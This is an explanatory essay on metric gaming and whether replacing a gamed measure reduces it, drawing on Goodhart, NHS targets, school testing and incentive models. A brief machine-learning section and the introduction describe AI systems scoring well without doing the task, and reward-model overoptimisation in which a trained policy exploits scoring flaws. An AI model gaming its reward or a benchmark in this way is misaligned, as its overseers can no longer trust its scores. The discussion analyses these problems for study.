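# Does replacing a gamed metric reduce gaming?

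## Measures, targets and gaming

Organisations often cannot observe what they care about, so they use a number in its place. School authorities want children to read well, so they look at test scores. Health ministries want prompt treatment, so they count the minutes or months that patients wait. Such a number is called a measure, or metric. It becomes a target when someone attaches rewards or penalties to it. The stakes are what the people or organisations being measured gain or lose depending on their score. Gaming means getting a better score by methods that do not improve, or that harm, what the measure stands for.

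*Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) describes Soviet production statistics as distorted by their use as success indicators. In another example of gaming, some AI systems earn high marks without doing the task well. A common remedy is to replace the measure, but this works only if the gaming does not move to the new one, and people disagree about how often that happens.

### Goodhart and Campbell

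The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to manage the quantity of money to help control inflation. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In a recollection that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

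The British episode behind the remark shows the mechanism. In 1971 the Bank of England ended its ceilings on bank lending, and the large banks gave up a cartel that had fixed their interest rates. Economists' equations for predicting M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, had fitted the earlier years quite well. After the reform they kept predicting too little, as the Bank's own study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, reported. Goodhart (2014) explains why in *Competition and Credit Control*. Banks competing for business raised the rates they paid on deposits and held down the rates they charged on loans. At times in 1972 and 1973 deposits paid more than loans cost, so a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. Each round added to M3 and changed little else in the economy. Over six months of 1973 M3 grew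 at an annual rate of almost 30%. An internal study attributed perhaps a third of that period's forecast error to this borrowing.

Before the reform, Goodhart had urged the Bank to give more weight to M1, a narrower total. The Bank did not, and M1 stayed close to what the old equations predicted. This is only weak evidence for switching measures, because the equations might have failed for M1 too if the Bank had made it the target.

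The companies in this story wanted the interest. They were not trying to raise M3, and no one paid them to. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) therefore separates Goodhart's concern from Donald Campbell's. Goodhart's was that a statistical relationship fails when the rules change. Campbell, an American social scientist, studied how people exploit the numbers used to judge them.

Campbell, writing in the 1970s about the evaluation of public programmes, claimed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought this was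 because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little. He also cited the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Some departments under pressure to raise this rate left complaints unrecorded. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the practice distorted both the clearance rate and the sentencing.

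In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is more absolute than either original. Goodhart qualified his claim with "tend to", and Campbell described corruption as increasing with the consequences attached to the number. The difference matters for anyone who wants to replace a measure, because if every target failed completely, no measure would work better as a target than any other.

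### Four ways a score can rise

From 2001 the English National Health Service published a rating of zero to three stars for each of its local organisations, called trusts, based largely on targets. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) point out that when a trust reports success, the ministry cannot tell from the report alone how the trust achieved it, and their evidence covers four possibilities.

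Emergency care may really have improved. In 2002, 23% of patients in accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 the figure had fallen to 5.3%, even though more people were coming. The National Audit Office also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

Staff may have shifted effort toward what the target counts. Some hospitals brought in extra staff during the week when the ministry measured waiting times, and cancelled operations to free capacity. Emergency department patients got faster care that week, but patients elsewhere and in unmeasured weeks were worse off. A 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom predicts this kind of shift wherever a target leaves out part of the job.

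A hospital trust may have exploited how targets were scored. One target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and classed them as beds. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

Another possibility is that someone falsified the data. Ambulances had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. In a third of ambulance trusts, investigators found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. A graph of response times should show a ragged decline, but in the suspect trusts there was a spike at eight minutes.

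Exploiting the rule and falsifying data are plainly gaming, but shifted effort is harder to classify. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (Eduwonkette, 2008) retells an example from the Harvard testing specialist Daniel Koretz that shows why. A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, and a vocabulary test has room for perhaps 40. A teacher who drills the class on those 40 has taught something real, but the drilling can raise the score to full marks while adding less than 0.4% to an 11,000-word vocabulary.

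The inflation gap is the part of a rise in scores that doesn't reflect a rise in what the scores are meant to measure. Estimating it requires an audit measure, which is a second measure of the same thing with no stakes attached. If the target score goes from S₀ to S₁ while the audit score goes from A₀ to A₁ on a comparable scale, the estimated gap is (S₁ − S₀) − (A₁ − A₀).

The subtraction has to use changes in the two measures, because their levels can differ from the start for reasons other than gaming. According to official figures, 96% of emergency patients in 2004/05 were through within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported that. The 19-point difference is suspicious, but patients may always have remembered their waits as longer than they were. Two years earlier the survey figure had been 69%, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. The subtraction can't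 be done exactly, because the official figure that Bevan and Hood give for that earlier year is the number of trusts that had at least 90% of patients through in time (139 of 158), not the overall percentage of patients.

### What a measurer can change

Someone who suspects gaming has several options short of giving up measurement. For the vocabulary test they would look like this:

- A refresh swaps in 40 other words and leaves the kind of question alone.
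- A change of format tests the same knowledge in another way. Students might write a sentence with each word where they used to pick a definition from four.
- A change in the quantity measured puts something else in place of vocabulary, such as how well students understand a page of prose.
- Further measures, perhaps an essay and a reading test, can stand beside the vocabulary score.
- The school authority can remove the stakes, which means giving the same test and no longer rewarding or punishing anyone for the result.

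"Replacement" here covers a new format and a new quantity. A refresh does not count, because the measure stays the same.

Different changes to a test prevent different kinds of gaming. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that inflating scores requires some knowledge of the coming test's content, format, style or scoring. Replacing the words on a vocabulary test stops teachers from raising scores by drilling the old ones. Teachers can still train students to eliminate wrong answers in multiple-choice questions unless the format changes too. Neither change prevents a school from dropping history to make time for vocabulary.

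Adding measures also has limits. The star ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a study cited by Bevan and Hood found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care.

Removing the stakes can worsen performance, as a comparison within the United Kingdom suggests. All four countries adopted the eight-minute ambulance target, but only England tied it to a public rating. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England met the target and that the others missed it by wide margins. Some of England's lead came from the "corrected" times, so the true difference was smaller than the reported one. Even so, weak stakes do not seem to have served patients in the other three countries well.

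### What "less optimisation" can mean

A claim that a new measure reduced optimisation toward the score could mean that people spend less effort on the score, that the inflation gap shrinks, or that less harm comes to whatever the measure leaves out. These changes may not occur together.

The eye department of one large English hospital had a target for how long new patients waited for a first appointment. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Bevan and Hood, drawing on a parliamentary committee's report, write that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that the true number is probably higher.

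The hospital had not falsified anything. If the measure stood for prompt first appointments, the inflation gap was close to zero, and the harm fell on people the measure did not count. A hospital that instead meets the same target by altering dates on its waiting list, as some trusts did, has a large inflation gap. But it spends almost no effort on the score, and its follow-up patients keep their appointments.

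Suppose inspectors make it impossible to alter the dates. The dishonest hospital then has to find real appointments for new patients, and these are most easily taken from the follow-up clinic. The inflation gap falls, but the hospital spends more effort on the score and does more harm. An evaluator who checked only whether the reported waits were true would call the reform a success.

If the measure was meant to stand for good eye care as a whole, the lost sight could fairly be counted as part of the inflation gap. But that would require an audit measure of eye care as a whole, and the hospital's case came to light through incident forms and a parliamentary inquiry rather than through such a measure.

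### Benchmarks, reward models and policies

In machine learning, the usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset split into parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. MNIST, for example, is a classic benchmark made up of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify each digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

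Developers fit a model to one part of the data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set, because a model can score perfectly on examples it has memorised. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The trick fails when a benchmark's questions or answers get into the training data, which is called contamination. This can happen on purpose, or by accident because developers gather much of their data from the web.

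Companies have reasons to game benchmarks on purpose. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, chief executives have told shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, and it counts deliberate training on the evaluation data as a form of benchmark gaming.

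Developers also use scores to train models. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark which they prefer. A model called the reward model learns to predict these preferences and scores new answers. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, repeating this cycle many times can lead to overoptimisation, which means training past the point where the answers start to get worse while their scores keep rising.

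A developer who tunes toward a benchmark is different from a policy that an algorithm trains on a score. The developer has sales and a reputation at stake, so its staff read the leaderboard, choose training data with the benchmark in mind, and release whichever version did best. The model may never have received its benchmark score as a training signal. When an algorithm trains a policy, it uses the score directly to update the parameters, and gaming can occur without anyone intending it. If the reward model rates long answers too highly, training will make answers longer.

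Replacing a benchmark changes the developer's incentives, and so affects its decisions about the next system. A new reward model instead changes the next adjustment to the policy, which starts from parameters that the old reward model has already shaped. Both pressures can affect the same product when a developer trains a policy by reward on tasks that resemble a benchmark it hopes to top.

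## The argument that gaming follows the new target

Replacing a gamed measure does not remove the reason people had for gaming it. If a school's budget or a manager's bonus still depends on a number, the people involved will study the new number as closely as the old one.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) retells a case from colonial Hanoi. In 1902, French officials who feared bubonic plague paid rat catchers for every dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the number of rats underground did not seem to fall. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying for tails instead. Soon people noticed rats without tails running through the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty and released them when the programme ended.

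The new measure was worse than the old one in an obvious way, since a rat can lose its tail and live. The officials also opened the bounty to the general population around the time of the switch, so some of the trouble may have come from the larger number of bounty hunters. Still, the story fits a general argument:

1. The stakes stay attached to the number when the number changes.
2. The new measure is also incomplete, meaning that some actions raise it without improving what it stands for.
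3. The people being measured can find those actions.
4. They can profit from them before the measure changes again.

If all four premises hold, gaming returns. But any of them can be false in a particular case, and a replacement could then work. The argument also doesn't establish how much gaming returns. If it returned at a tenth of its old level, the argument would be correct, but the replacement would still have been worth making.

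### A model of effort

Economists have a model that helps answer how much gaming follows the new target. In older models of incentive pay, a worker had one task and worked harder at it when paid for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the worker several tasks, so pay also affects how the worker divides effort among them. Each activity has a cost to the worker, a value to the employer and an effect on the measured result. The worker adds effort to an activity until the last bit costs as much as it earns.

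Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a model of this kind to describe performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what creates value. Risk comes from luck and noise in the measure. The example below leaves out risk.

Suppose a worker can do real work (a₁), exploit a loophole in the old measure (a₂) or exploit a loophole in its replacement (a₃):

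- True value = a₁
- Old score = a₁ + 2a₂
- New score = a₁ + 2a₃
- Cost to the worker = ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

Let the stakes be 1, so each point of score earns one unit of pay. Under the old score, a little more real work earns 1 per unit and costs a₁ per unit, so the worker stops at a₁ = 1. The old loophole earns 2 per unit, so the worker stops at a₂ = 2. The new loophole earns nothing yet. Effort is therefore (1, 2, 0), and real work contributes only 1 of the 5 points in the score.

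After the switch, effort is (1, 0, 2) and the score is 5 again. An inspector looking only for the old trick would find it gone, but the worker is gaming exactly as much as before.

Now suppose the new loophole has a weight of 0.5 instead of 2. Effort becomes (1, 0, 0.5), so gaming falls by three quarters. The score becomes more accurate, but the employer gets no extra real work, because in this model effort on one activity does not make the others more tiring.

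Many workers have limited effort to give, so for them gaming takes the place of real work. We can represent this limit by fixing the sum of the squared efforts at 5, its value under the old score. The worker still divides effort in proportion to the weights, 1 for real work and 0.5 for the loophole, which now gives (2, 0, 1). The worker does twice as much real work and half as much gaming as under the old score.

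The employer could instead keep the old score and halve the stakes. Every activity then earns half as much, and effort falls to (0.5, 1, 0), which reduces both gaming and real work.

| Arrangement | Effort (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Score | True value | Inflation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| New score, loophole weight 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| New score, loophole weight 0.5 | (1, 0, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
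| New score, loophole weight 0.5, squares fixed at 5 | (2, 0, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Old score, half the stakes | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The inflation gaps in the table start from zero effort and use a₁ as the audit measure. Halving the stakes under the old score costs the employer 1.25 in pay (2.5 points at half a unit each). The new score with the small loophole costs the employer the same amount but yields twice as much real work. The worker's own cost is also the same in both cases. In this example, a measure with a smaller loophole, if one is available, is a better remedy than lower stakes.

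The employer may also want to change the stakes once the measure is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom look for the contract that maximizes the two sides' total benefit after costs. With stakes s, the old score produces a value of s at a cost of 2.5s², so the best stakes are 0.2. With the smaller loophole, the cost is only 0.625s², and the best stakes rise to 0.8. Real work then quadruples from 0.2 to 0.8, while gaming moves from the old loophole to the new one but stays at 0.4. The amount of gaming alone therefore would not show that the replacement had helped.

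These results depend on the cost function. In much of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that only total effort matters to the worker, so an hour on any task is equally tiring. The worker therefore puts all the effort into whatever pays best. A loophole with a weight of 2 would displace all real work under either score, and one with a weight of 0.5 would attract no effort. So a replacement can eliminate gaming without being perfect if real work pays better than the loophole and the worker can easily move between them.

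### How the premises can fail

An employer can stop tying pay to the metric, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give an example in which this is the best choice. A homeowner who hires a building contractor can check whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of that care. Because the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided between tasks, any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all the effort into speed. The homeowner therefore does better with a fixed price.

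The result depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus. In the worked example above, nobody is, so zero stakes would produce zero effort. The ambulance services outside England, where weak stakes went with missed targets, suggest that real organisations can be closer to the worked example. Changing the stakes can also make a replacement harder to judge. If a school authority introduces a new test and relaxes the penalties in the same year, the lighter penalties may explain any fall in gaming.

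Finding a complete measure is much harder. John and colleagues give three reasons. Many goals cannot be observed directly. Nobody can foresee every way people might respond to a measure. And choosing consistently among candidates requires ranking them, which means reducing everything to one number, even if that number combines many others. Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, adds a reason that applies to companies. Investors care about the cash a company has yet to earn, which no one can measure in advance, so he calls all measures of economic performance second best.

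But a replacement needs only to be less distorted than the measure before it, and some second-best measures are good. Meyer's example is the thermometer that charities use to show how much donors have pledged. Organisers can compare the reading with last year's on the same date and predict the final total quite well, as long as the goal doesn't suddenly double or triple.

Rewarding performance on an incomplete measure can also improve the work it leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss teachers whose pay depends on tests of basic skills, while nobody can measure how well they teach higher-order thinking. The reward helps both kinds of teaching if one makes the other easier, but it harms the teaching of higher-order thinking if the two compete for the teacher's time. When they compete, the school might assign them to different teachers and pay only the basic-skills teacher by results. This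 is an alternative to replacing the measure because it changes the job instead.

People can usually find a gap in a metric easily because they know the work better than the measurer does. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) describes an agreement in the British National Health Service that no patient should spend more than two years on a waiting list for an operation. The wait was counted from the first hospital consultation, so staff postponed the consultation, which reduced the reported wait but not the real one. Counting from the family doctor's referral would have closed that particular gap.

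In a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues, Moldoveanu treats this difference in knowledge as the general cause of the problem, since the people being measured see more of the task, spend more time on it and think harder about it. John and colleagues reply that gaming does not require intelligence. In some fish species, females prefer redder males, and the usual red pigments are thought to reflect good health. Males of some of these species have evolved to make other red pigments, which may take fewer resources to make. Males that happened to have these pigments presumably attracted mates and passed the trait on, without any fish looking for a loophole. A policy in training can also come upon a trick without planning to.

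A loophole therefore has to be hard to reach, even by accident, and not just hard to understand. The safest score is one that cannot rise unless the real quantity rises too. Biologists call this kind of signal an index signal, though they disagree about how many signals in nature qualify.

A loophole may not be worth exploiting. In the worked example, a loophole with weight k raises the worker's pay, after the cost of effort, by k²/2 per period, which is 2 for the large loophole and 0.125 for the small one. Suppose that discovering either loophole has a one-time cost of 1. The worker would recover this in half a period with the large loophole and in eight periods with the small one. If the employer changes the measure every five periods, a worker who knows this will look for the large loophole and ignore the small one. Making a loophole a quarter as rewarding per unit of effort therefore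 makes it a sixteenth as profitable, so the employer can keep the measure much longer before gaming it becomes worthwhile.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider a company whose investors want both profits and social impact, where profits are easier to measure. Strong rewards for profit would normally pull the manager away from impact. If the company appoints someone who cares more about impact than the investors do, the two biases offset each other, and the company can reward profit strongly without distorting how the manager divides resources. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for careful selection, and rejects paying more for the badly measured goal because this would make gaming worse. Adding rewards for whatever a narrow measure neglected may therefore create a target that is easier to game than the old one, if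 the neglected quantity is hard to measure.

### Measures that run down

Gaming is only one of the reasons why organisations replace measures. In a 1994 article called *The Performance Paradox*, the organisational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that performance measures run down with use. A measure that once separated good performers from bad ones gradually stops doing so. Van Thiel and Leeuw summarise the four processes that Meyer and Gupta hold responsible:

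- Positive learning: people really improve, until nearly everyone does well and the measure no longer picks out the bad performers.
- Perverse learning: people discover what the measure covers and raise their scores without performing better overall.
- Selection: the organisation replaces its poor performers with better ones, so the remaining differences are small.
- Suppression: the differences persist but the organisation ignores them.

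Only perverse learning is gaming. Positive learning and selection are intended effects of a measure, but all of these processes can make scores too similar to tell people apart. Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, argues that improvement in a measure usually shrinks the differences in it, whether or not performance has improved. His cases include batting averages in major-league baseball, the length of hospital stays and emergency shutdowns at nuclear power plants. It is hard to see how a batter could fake a hit, so smaller differences between batters' averages are poor evidence of gaming. Shorter hospital stays are harder to interpret, because the hospital may have treated patients better or sent them home too soon.

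A measure can also fail while performance improves. Van Thiel and Leeuw report a study of the Dutch police by Wiebrens and Essers. The share of crimes solved was falling, but the police were arresting more offenders and courts were punishing more of them. A larger share of crime was violent, and the measure gave serious and minor crimes equal weight. The police were also arresting more groups who had committed a single offence together, such as vandalism, which lowered the number of crimes solved per arrest. Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the measure should be replaced. The argument that gaming follows the target does not count against their advice, because gaming did not cause the problem.

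Meyer concludes that managers have to keep examining their measures and introduce new ones as the old ones deteriorate. The new measures are often quite different. An Encyclopedia.pub entry that lists Meyer and Gupta's article among its references states that new metrics tend to be weakly correlated with old ones, so an organisation's position on one is a poor guide to its position on the other.

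Once an old measure has stopped separating good hospitals from bad ones, a new measure that followed it closely could not separate them either. Anyone who wants to tell hospitals apart again will therefore choose a measure that behaves differently, so the difference alone doesn't show that the new measure is free of the old gaming. The new measure may be better, may measure something else, or may be mostly noise. Finding out which requires an audit measure.

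Meyer and Gupta's thesis therefore only partly supports the claim that gaming follows the target. It predicts that a new measure will eventually need replacing, but this can happen because the measure worked and everyone improved, not only because people gamed it.

### The proxy treadmill

Biologists have described a cycle of gaming and replacement in pregnancy. In some primates and in horses, the mother's body once used luteinising hormone as a sign that an early embryo was healthy. Embryos evolved a hormone that imitates it, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers came to require more of the hormone and embryos came to produce more, until the quantities were enormous. Embryos also evolved chemical changes that keep the hormone in the blood longer.

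Dakota McCoy and David Haig, who described this history in 2020, named the pattern the proxy treadmill. John and colleagues, with McCoy among them, extend it to schools, universities and governments. They use "proxy" for a measure that someone rewards or selects by, and "regulator" for whoever does the rewarding or selecting. The people or organisms being judged find a cheaper way to produce the proxy, and the regulator responds by demanding more of it or changing it. They expect three results:

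- Instability, because each response gives people a reason to look for another trick.
- Escalation, as when grades and publication counts keep rising.
- Elaboration, as when universities add extracurricular activities to exam grades as a condition of entry.

On this view, replacing a metric only restarts the gaming, because any change to the proxy creates new opportunities to game it. John and colleagues think that pressure to game a proxy arises whenever it has consequences for those being judged and the system is complex enough that they can raise the proxy without serving the goal. These two conditions correspond to the premises about stakes and incompleteness. John and colleagues also suggest that more complex systems are more prone to the problem, but say that this still needs rigorous testing.

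Sometimes a regulator cannot end the cycle of gaming alone. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy.

However, John and colleagues do not claim that the pressure is always irresistible. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose money and change its methods, or go bankrupt, so competition limits how bad its measures can get. They also cite a history of drug regulation in which companies repeatedly found ways around the rules and regulators repeatedly revised them, while medicines became much safer. Policymakers therefore need to know whether each round leaves less harm than the one before, which they cannot infer just from the fact that gaming returns.

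The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several challenge parts of the account. Nonacs questions whether the standard example from nature, the peacock's tail, is a failure. A peahen that chooses a showy mate tends to have showy sons, who also attract mates, so the tail may be part of what she is selecting for. John and colleagues answer that one can always find some goal at which a system is succeeding, so a claim of failure makes sense only after someone has specified the goal. The same applies to claims about replacing a metric. If a school authority switches from a vocabulary test to a reading test and redefines its goal to match, comparing gaming before and after the switch becomes almost meaningless.

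Kapeller and colleagues object that many bad measures were bad from the start. Of the three examples they discuss from academic life, they find that only the evaluation of research clearly involves a measure that got worse because people pursued it. In reply, John and colleagues call this kind of decline "closed failure" and use "open failure" for a measure that is poor for other reasons. They consider the distinction important because relying more heavily on a measure may help when the failure is open but tends to do harm when it is closed. The distinction also affects whether replacing a measure helps. If the number of a scientist's public appearances was never a good guide to their effect on society, a better count would solve the problem, at least until people had a reason to chase the new count.

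Harris's commentary asks when the treadmill runs at all, and his answer depends on three speeds:

- how fast those who rely on a signal change the importance they give it
- how fast those who send the signal can increase it
- how fast the senders find cheaper ways to produce it

If a signal stays equally hard to produce and those who rely on it adjust quickly, a hard-to-produce signal can stay reliable, although errors in reading it may still start a cycle of inflation and adjustment. If senders quickly find easier methods, even signals that were hard to produce eventually become inflated, unless something else limits how fast they can grow. If those who rely on the signal adjust slowly, the cycle slows down, but only because they keep trusting an inflated signal.

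A measure that an organisation has kept for decades may be very hard to game, or it may be thoroughly gamed and nobody has acted. An outsider cannot tell which from the number of replacements.

The commentary by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues comes closest to defending replacement. They recommend using several different measures and continually reconsidering them. This makes changing measures part of the remedy, whereas John and colleagues describe it as a symptom. John and colleagues largely agree with the recommendation. They still hold that any consistent ranking comes down to a single number that people can game, but they accept that a variety of measures can reduce the risk or delay the damage. They also suggest that a regulator might keep each measure long enough for people to improve on it and drop it before they learn to game it. This would make the fourth premise false and leave the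 other three true. It works only if improving takes less time than learning to game, so it would have failed in Hanoi, where cutting off a rat's tail was easier than killing the rat.

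## What a fall in scores after a switch shows

Scores often fall when a school authority replaces a test. If students had learned as much as the old scores suggested, they should do about as well on any fair test of the same material, so it is tempting to blame the whole fall on gaming. But there are four common causes, and several can act at once:

- Gaming of the old test: teachers had trained students in ways that raised the old score and little else, and the training doesn't carry over.
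- Selection: someone is following the old test's top scorers, who were partly lucky, and their luck does not repeat.
- A harder test: the new questions, or the standards for a given score, are more demanding.
- An unfamiliar format: students know the material but lose marks because they have not seen questions like these before.

| Cause | Whose scores fall | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming of the old test | Mostly schools that prepared students for that test | Compare past gains on it with gains on an audit measure |
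| Selection | People or schools picked for high scores (those picked for low scores rise) | Look at the average of everyone tested |
| A harder test | Nearly everyone | Give both tests to students who have prepared for neither |
| An unfamiliar format | Nearly everyone, at first | Let some students practise the format beforehand |

### Luck among top scorers

Every test score depends partly on luck, such as which questions came up and how the student felt that morning. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between the people who take it. If the reliability is r, people who score z standard deviations above the mean will score, on average, r × z standard deviations above it on a new version of the same test.

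Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and a performer scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score on the fresh test is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, a fall of half a standard deviation even without gaming.

This happens because, among people who scored 2.5, those of slightly lower ability who had a good day outnumber those of higher ability who had a bad one. Luck added 0.5 to their scores on average. On the fresh test their luck averages zero, so their average score should fall by 0.5. If it actually fell by 0.9, only the remaining 0.4 would need another explanation.

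The expected fall is larger if the new test measures something slightly different, because r is then the correlation between the two tests, which is usually lower than the reliability of either. With a correlation of 0.6, the same performer's expected score is 1.5.

The same effect raises low scores. Someone 2.5 standard deviations below the mean should rise to 2.0 below, so luck does not change the average of the whole group, and a fall in a whole state's average needs another explanation. But a group picked for its high scores will score lower after a switch even if nobody gamed anything. This happens when a newspaper follows last year's ten best schools through a change of test, or when a researcher tries only the leading AI models on a fresh copy of a benchmark.

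### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied an unnamed large, poor, urban school district in the United States. The district published each school's median score. It used one commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986 and another of much the same format from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 of the district's schools.

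The scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which was the national median for students tested in spring, and each 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year. These are the results for the median school:

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
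| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed. They then recovered, and much of the rise came between the first and second years of the new test. By 1990 the district could report that its students were doing as well as ever, but on the test used in 1986 they scored about four months below that year's students.

The researchers attributed the first fall to unfamiliarity and to harder norms, the national results a publisher uses to define an average score. The new test's norms were seven years more recent. When the researchers converted the 1990 results on the old test to newer norms, the mathematics median dropped from 3.83 to 3.7. Harder norms may explain a month or two of the first fall, but the two tests' scales differ too much to calculate this exactly. Selection cannot explain the fall, because the medians cover all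 the sampled schools, not just the best ones.

With comparable norms, the median school in 1990 scored about six months higher on the new test than on the old one. Several things besides gaming could still explain that gap, so the researchers made further comparisons.

The researchers first gave about 135 students a parallel form of the new test, with different questions and no consequences. Their scores were within a month of schooling of the official ones. Low motivation had evidently not lowered the students' scores much, and teachers had probably not just drilled the exact questions. However, the students had taken the official test a few weeks earlier, and that practice could have hidden a small effect of low motivation or drilling.

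The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the new test in other formats, including open-ended questions. They adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts that did not use the new test for accountability. After this adjustment, 707 students in the original district still scored seven months lower in mathematics on the researchers' test than on the new test. This is the study's best evidence of gaming, because a harder or less familiar test should also have affected students in the comparison districts, who had no special preparation for either test.

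The parallel form was in effect a refresh, and it left the mathematics scores almost unchanged, but changing the format or the test lowered them by six or seven months. The students' advantage must have come from something that the two forms of the official test shared, such as the style of the questions or the topics they emphasised.

The four-month fall on the old test between 1986 and 1990 shows roughly how much preparation for that test had raised the 1986 score. By 1990 the corresponding estimate for the new test was about six months, so the switch does not seem to have reduced gaming in mathematics for long. This conclusion assumes that students' real knowledge of mathematics changed little between 1986 and 1990, which nobody measured.

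In reading, by contrast, scores fell by eight months at the switch and had regained only one month by 1990. On comparable norms, the median school did about equally well on the two tests, though students still scored three months lower on the specially written test than on the official one. The larger initial fall was thus followed by less sign of gaming, so the size of the fall was a poor guide to what the schools would do next.

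In mathematics, one school scored three years and three months lower on the old test than on the new one in 1990, and five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower. The largest gaps will be partly due to chance, but chance should produce large gaps in both directions. Only five schools did better on the old test, and none by more than about three months. Changes in the student population do not explain the overall decline either, since the average school's minority enrolment had barely changed.

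### Stakes or security?

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) attributes score inflation to lax test security, not to high stakes. In the 1980s, a West Virginia physician, John Cannell, found that every state reported above-average scores on nationally normed elementary tests. Districts often bought these tests and ran them without outside supervision, so staff could see the questions in advance and reuse the same form for years. By Phelps's definition, all but one of the tests were low-stakes, because no law or regulation attached direct consequences to the scores.

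Among the 20 states for which Phelps had complete data, those that also had a separate high-stakes test showed about 6.5 percentage points less inflation on these tests than those that did not, after he allowed for other factors. The result was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Test security had no clear effect in the same analysis, which fits poorly with his own explanation, though he points out that states may have described the security of a different test when they answered Cannell's survey. Because the tests were mostly low-stakes, the comparison cannot show what happens when an authority attaches stakes to a test.

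His criticisms of the 1991 study are more serious. The researchers never named the tests, so nobody can compare their content or repeat the work. Schools may have changed what they taught over four years. Phelps also doubts that the official test had real stakes if students did equally well on the parallel form, because students normally try harder when a test counts.

The specially written test matched the official test's content and was given in the same period, so differences in content or timing are less likely to explain lower scores on it. Results on the parallel form also suggest that poor security was not the main cause. If teachers had been drilling leaked questions, scores should have fallen when the questions changed.

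Koretz says in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015) that teachers in the district felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no tangible sanctions. He thinks the pressure is what matters, and told Tes, an education magazine, that a "strategy of applied anxiety" can be enough. Phelps took this as an admission that the test had no stakes in a later review of a book by Koretz.

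They disagree partly about what "high stakes" means. Phelps reserves the term for consequences such as losing a job or being refused a diploma. Yet he also suggests that administrators inflated low-stakes scores to advertise their own performance, which would mean their reputations were at stake. Tighter security would stop some of their methods but would not remove that motive.

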